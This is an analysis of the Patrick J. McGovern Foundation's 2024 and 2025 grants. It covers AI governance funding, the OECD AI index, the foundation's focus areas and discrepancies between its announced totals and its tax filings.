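The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, received $300,000 for its AI Governance Lab. The lab opened in October 2023 under Miranda Bogen, who had managed AI policy at Meta. It works on the practical details of regulation, such as how to audit an AI system, reduce its biases and build in safety procedures from the start. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* names the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment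 among the lab's other funders.

The lab at first focused on more immediate concerns than the AI Safety Fund did. Kevin Bankston, the lab's senior adviser, told the privacy association IAPP that regulators had to deal with existential worries and present harms together, and that the focus must also stay on the "everyday AI systems" people already use. The difference between the lab's concerns and the fund's has since become less clear. *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*, a later newsletter from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes the group's work studying the training data and evaluations of new models and pressing companies to reveal more about their safety training.

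The international bodies received more. UNESCO's $1.5 million grant, one of the two largest in the category, had a very broad stated purpose, "to promote ethical governance of AI". The OECD received $1 million for a more specific project, an index of how well countries' policies and institutions support trustworthy AI.

The index combines many measures into scores under five headings, which match the five recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI principles. Governments can use it to see where they are weak compared with others. The OECD warns against reading it as a ranking, and it does not measure how ready a country is for AI overall. The index also covers support for innovation and the spread of AI, so it helps promote AI as well as govern it, as the World Economic Forum's alliance does.

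McGovern funded the project and had a say in the design because its staff sat on the expert group, which met eight times over two years. The project took longer than planned. Its aims, listed on an early OECD project page, *AI Index*, included informing a review of the AI principles due in 2024 and covering as many countries as possible. The OECD updated the principles in May 2024 but did not publish the technical paper, *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), until February 2026, and the index still covers only OECD members.

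## The annual lists of 2024 and 2025

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced a total of $73.5 million for 2024, 11 percent more than for 2023, but the grants it listed added up to about $700,000 less than the year before. The 2024 list, published on 17 December, has 149 grants totaling $62,241,754. For 2025, the foundation announced $75.8 million, which is $12.4 million more than the sum of the grants it listed.

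### Policy grants in 2024

The 2024 release lists three priorities: partnerships with 144 nonprofits, universities and public bodies; AI tools built for long-term social benefit; and new institutions to deal with the opportunities and problems of AI.

The three largest grants were $1.5 million each. UNESCO's was for the ethical governance of AI, through policy frameworks and networks of civil society groups. The World Resources Institute's was for its Data Lab, and Conservation International's was partly for an AI tool that evaluates natural climate solutions, such as projects to restore forests. Eight grants were for $1 million or more, down from 15 in 2023 and 24 in 2022.

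Several of the policy grants went to groups that challenge the use of AI from outside government. Amnesty International received $750,000 for its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which helps civil society groups evaluate AI systems and pursue accountability for the harm those systems cause. The Algorithmic Justice League received $250,000 to detect such harm and help people seek redress. TechTonic Justice received $100,000 to give low-income communities a say in how AI is used on them.

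The Trust & Safety Tooling Hub, a new organisation, received $1 million to supply companies of all sizes with open-source safety tools. Online platforms use these tools to find and remove scams, harassment and illegal images. Large platforms can build their own, so free software should help small ones most. The foundation lists the grant under Emergent AI, but the grant funds software and has little to do with rules for AI.

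Another $1 million supported a programme on responsible technology at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science. The release also mentions a White House commitment on public interest technology, which McGovern joined alongside the Ford Foundation and others.

### Public institutions and foresight in 2025

The release of 16 December 2025 names no US government programme among the foundation's partners. Its official endorsements come from the UN's technology envoy and the head of India's AI programme. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 is a likely reason, though the foundation does not give one. The work funded at the Environmental Policy Innovation Center also moved away from supporting federal agencies. The center received $500,000 in 2024 to help agencies adopt environmental data and technology, and $650,000 in 2025, mainly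 to restore access to federal climate data.

In a new argument, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also dismissed talk of a "global AI race" and asked whether AI would concentrate power or strengthen public institutions and people's control over their own lives. It said that communities should help design and govern the systems that affect them, and that governments need the skills to evaluate and regulate AI.

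This position is reasonable but hard to test, since almost any grant to a nonprofit could count as strengthening a community. A few grants fit it closely. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group in Chile, received $250,000 to expand its regional training in AI governance. LAPIN, a policy group in Brasília, received $250,000, up from $100,000 in 2024, to help Indigenous people take part in AI governance.

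The more obvious novelty is foresight, the practice of working through possible futures so that institutions can prepare for them. The word appears in the stated purposes of four grants in 2025 and none in 2024:

- The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, received $1 million for foresight tools to help policymakers with "AI-era governance".
- The Munich Security Conference received $250,000 for a group on security risks caused by AI.
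- Blue Star Families, a charity for military families, received $250,000 to bring experts together on how AI affects state power.
- The Elders, a group of former political leaders, received $200,000 to consider AI and the future of cooperation between countries.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies received $1 million to draw up plans for AI centres in countries that lack them. Its predecessor, the UN technology envoy's office, received $1.5 million in 2022.

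UNESCO and the OECD, which received $2 million between them in 2024, are not on the 2025 list. In 2025 the foundation gave the same amount to the Council on Foreign Relations and the UN office, so its spending on large international policy bodies mostly shifted to different recipients rather than growing.

### Clinics, power grids and newsrooms

Most of the money still went to applied work. The totals below come from the foundation's grants database, so they differ slightly from the press releases.

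| Focus area in database | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data as a Public Good | $13,108,000 (34 awards) | $7,683,333 (18) |
| Climate | $11,819,167 (23) | $11,750,000 (21) |
| Digital Health | $10,068,579 (27) | $9,014,508 (22) |
| Emergent AI | $9,984,377 (19) | $9,295,000 (23) |
| AI Fluency | $7,400,000 (20) | $6,577,500 (20) |
| Solidarity | $6,314,000 (12) | $8,835,500 (18) |
| Journalism & Media | $2,675,000 (9) | $8,375,000 (22) |
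| Creative Expression | $1,000,000 (4) | None |
| Intersections | None | $1,800,000 (4) |
| No label | $45,000 (1) | None |
| All | $62,414,123 (149) | $63,330,841 (148) |

More than half of the apparent fall in data funding comes from grants being listed under different headings. Ten organisations with data grants in 2024, including the World Resources Institute, received their 2025 grants under other headings. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which maps areas at risk of disaster, moved from another heading to data. If all 11 had kept their 2024 headings, data funding would have fallen by $2.3 million instead of $5.4 million.

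The growth in journalism funding is mostly real. Eleven organisations that had no grant in 2024 together received $4 million of the 2025 journalism funding. They include the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which received $600,000 to improve the AI features of its document-search software, and MuckRock, which received $500,000 to expand its AI tools for investigations and start a consulting service for smaller newsrooms.

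In health, Khushi Baby received $400,000 to expand its work on maternal and child health in India. Jhpiego received $700,000 to extend its model for scoring the risks of HIV patients in Nigeria.

Open Climate Fix is one project the foundation has continued to support. It uses machine learning to forecast solar output, which drops when clouds pass over. Grid operators must match electricity supply to demand from minute to minute, so they keep other power stations ready to cover these drops, many of them burning coal or gas. With better forecasts, operators can hold less in reserve and use more of the solar and wind power available.

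Its grants rose from $600,000 for the 2023 trial in Rajasthan to $750,000 in 2024 for expansion in India and $900,000 in 2025. The foundation presumably liked the results, though none of the three releases gives the accuracy of the forecasts.

The number of grants that name AI, machine learning or a related technique in their stated purpose rose from about 96 of the 149 listed for 2024 to about 128 of the 149 listed for 2025. Such grants made up 22 percent of the itemised total in 2022, a little under half in 2023, 65 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2025.

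Some of the increase comes from a change of wording. The Nature Conservancy received $750,000 for "Electronic Monitoring" in 2024 and the same amount for "AI-enabled electronic monitoring" in 2025. But wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase, which suggests a move towards applied AI.

### How much was for AI governance?

Emergent AI funding fell from about $13 million in 2023 to $10 million in 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025. Stanford HAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the AI Safety Fund account for the first drop. They received $3.5 million in total in 2023 and no Emergent AI grants in 2024. The second drop depends on how grants are labeled. The foundation lists its foresight grants to the Council on Foreign Relations and The Elders under "Intersections", and counting them as Emergent AI would raise the 2025 total to $10.5 million.

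Counting grants by purpose avoids this problem. The narrow count below uses the earlier definition of an AI governance grant and includes work to reduce the risks of AI models in general. It leaves out AI literacy, responsible use of AI by a single profession, and safety tools for one kind of harm. The wider count adds policy and foresight grants with looser purposes.

| Measure, using amounts in the releases | 2024 | 2025 |
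|---|---|---|
| Clear AI governance purpose | 17 grants, $6.7 million | 16 grants, $6.1 million |
| Share of itemised total | 11 percent | 10 percent |
| Of these, filed outside Emergent AI | 5 grants, $1.1 million | 2 grants, $1 million |
| With broader policy and foresight grants | 20 grants, $9.95 million | 22 grants, $10.1 million |
| Share of itemised total | 16 percent | 16 percent |

Grants listed under other categories include two of $500,000 in 2025, one to HealthAI and one to the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation to analyse AI policy and test for discrimination online. In 2024, the McGovern Foundation listed a $250,000 grant for artists' rights in AI and copyright under "Creative Expression".

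The wider count adds the Aspen Institute in both years, the National Science Foundation programme and the safety-tools hub in 2024, and the UN office and the four foresight grants in 2025. The hub would not qualify under stricter criteria. Looser criteria would put the Council on Foreign Relations in the narrow count, which would raise the 2025 share to 11 percent.

Governance's share has not grown since 2023, when it was 12 percent on the narrow count and 18 percent on the broad one, but the recipients have changed. Excluding UNESCO and the OECD, the narrow count rose from $4.7 million in 2024 to $6.1 million in 2025 because the foundation gave more to groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose AI Governance Lab received $500,000, up from $300,000.

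### What the headline totals measure

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation described the total it announced differently each year: $66.4 million "in support" for 2023, $73.5 million in "charitable contributions" for 2024, and $75.8 million in "charitable spend" for 2025. The tax returns suggest that the way it measured the total changed too.

| Year | Headline total | Itemised total | Grants in tax return | Charitable disbursements in tax return |
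|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No annual total | $30.1 million (database) | No reliable figure | $43.1 million |
| 2022 | None found | $60.3 million (database) | $66.2 million | $73.7 million |
| 2023 | $66.4 million | $62.9 million | $65.8 million | $73.7 million |
| 2024 | $73.5 million | $62.2 million | $66.2 million | $73.4 million |
| 2025 | $75.8 million | $63.4 million | No return yet | No return yet |

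The disbursements come from ProPublica. The grant figures come from GrantExec for 2022 and from Impala, a site that reproduces the expense lines of the returns, for 2023 and 2024.

The 2023 headline figure is close to the grants reported in that year's tax return. The 2024 figure is within about $100,000 of total charitable disbursements, which include the foundation's own charitable running costs. The announced increase of $7.1 million therefore very probably came from counting more kinds of spending. By the broader measure, the 2023 figure would have been $73.7 million, slightly more than the 2024 figure.

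For 2024, the gap between the list and the return has two parts:

$62.2 million in listed grants + $4.0 million in other grants + $7.2 million in other charitable costs = $73.4 million

Most of the $4 million went to organisations missing from the press list. Grantable lists two payments of about $1.1 million each to the Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund and one of about $1.1 million to the Boston Foundation, a community foundation. With SIRUM's unlisted $500,000 award, these total about $3.8 million.

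The payments to Fidelity and the Boston Foundation seem to be a regular part of the McGovern Foundation's giving. Granted lists $1.1 million to each in 2023, to support "the charitable purpose and activities of public charities". The final recipients of the money are unknown.

Staff could account for much of the $7.2 million. Salaries and benefits came to $5.7 million in 2024, but that includes people who manage investments or run the office. The foundation's technical staff advise grantees on handling data, testing models and assessing risks, which can reasonably be counted as charitable spending. The cost of that help is unclear because the summaries of the returns do not separate technical staff from other employees. Professional fees, events and other costs make up the rest of the $7.2 million.

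Instalments on earlier grants are a weaker explanation for the 2024 gap. The press lists already include many of them, and the unlisted payments leave little of the gap unexplained. Unpaid grants were also less than 1 percent of the foundation's $8.3 million in liabilities at the end of 2024, or under $83,000, according to the balance sheet on Impala. This is weak evidence, because a foundation can leave conditional promises off its balance sheet.

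Instalments and timing may explain more of the gap in the earlier years. In 2022, the grants in the return exceeded the awards in the database by about $6 million, and the $2.3 million paid to Fidelity accounts for less than half of that. In 2021, disbursements exceeded awards by $13 million. Payments for the $4.6 million January round could explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much the foundation paid that year on older grants.

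The cause of the $12.4 million gap in 2025 also can't be confirmed until the foundation files its return. If unlisted grants and running costs were the same as in 2024, they would account for about $11.2 million of it. The release is misleading because it describes the $75.8 million as spending "across 149 grants", but those grants add up to $63.4 million.

The returns also suggest that giving has been flat because McGovern distributes little more than the law requires. US law requires a private foundation to distribute roughly 5 percent of its investments each year, and the reasonable costs of its charitable work count towards that. By Grantable's figures, McGovern had to distribute $219.1 million for 2022 to 2024 and distributed $220.8 million. Its spending will therefore probably rise or fall with the value of its endowment.

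### Press coverage and 2026

News outlets reported the broader totals as grants. Philanthropy News Digest's *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI* describes "grants totaling $73.5 million" for 2024, and the foundation reposted the article on its website. In Devex, a news site on international development, *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) reported "more than $75 million in AI grantmaking". The 2024 figure is about $7 million too high even if the payments to Fidelity and the Boston Foundation count as grants. Devex's figure is probably too high by a similar amount, and Devex also counts every grant as an AI grant.

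The foundation published its last three annual lists between 16 and 20 December. A search in early December 2026 found no total for 2026. In March, the database listed four 2026 awards, worth $1,678,000. In September, the NYU Center on International Cooperation announced another in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center*, for work on AI and justice that includes national pilots in three countries.
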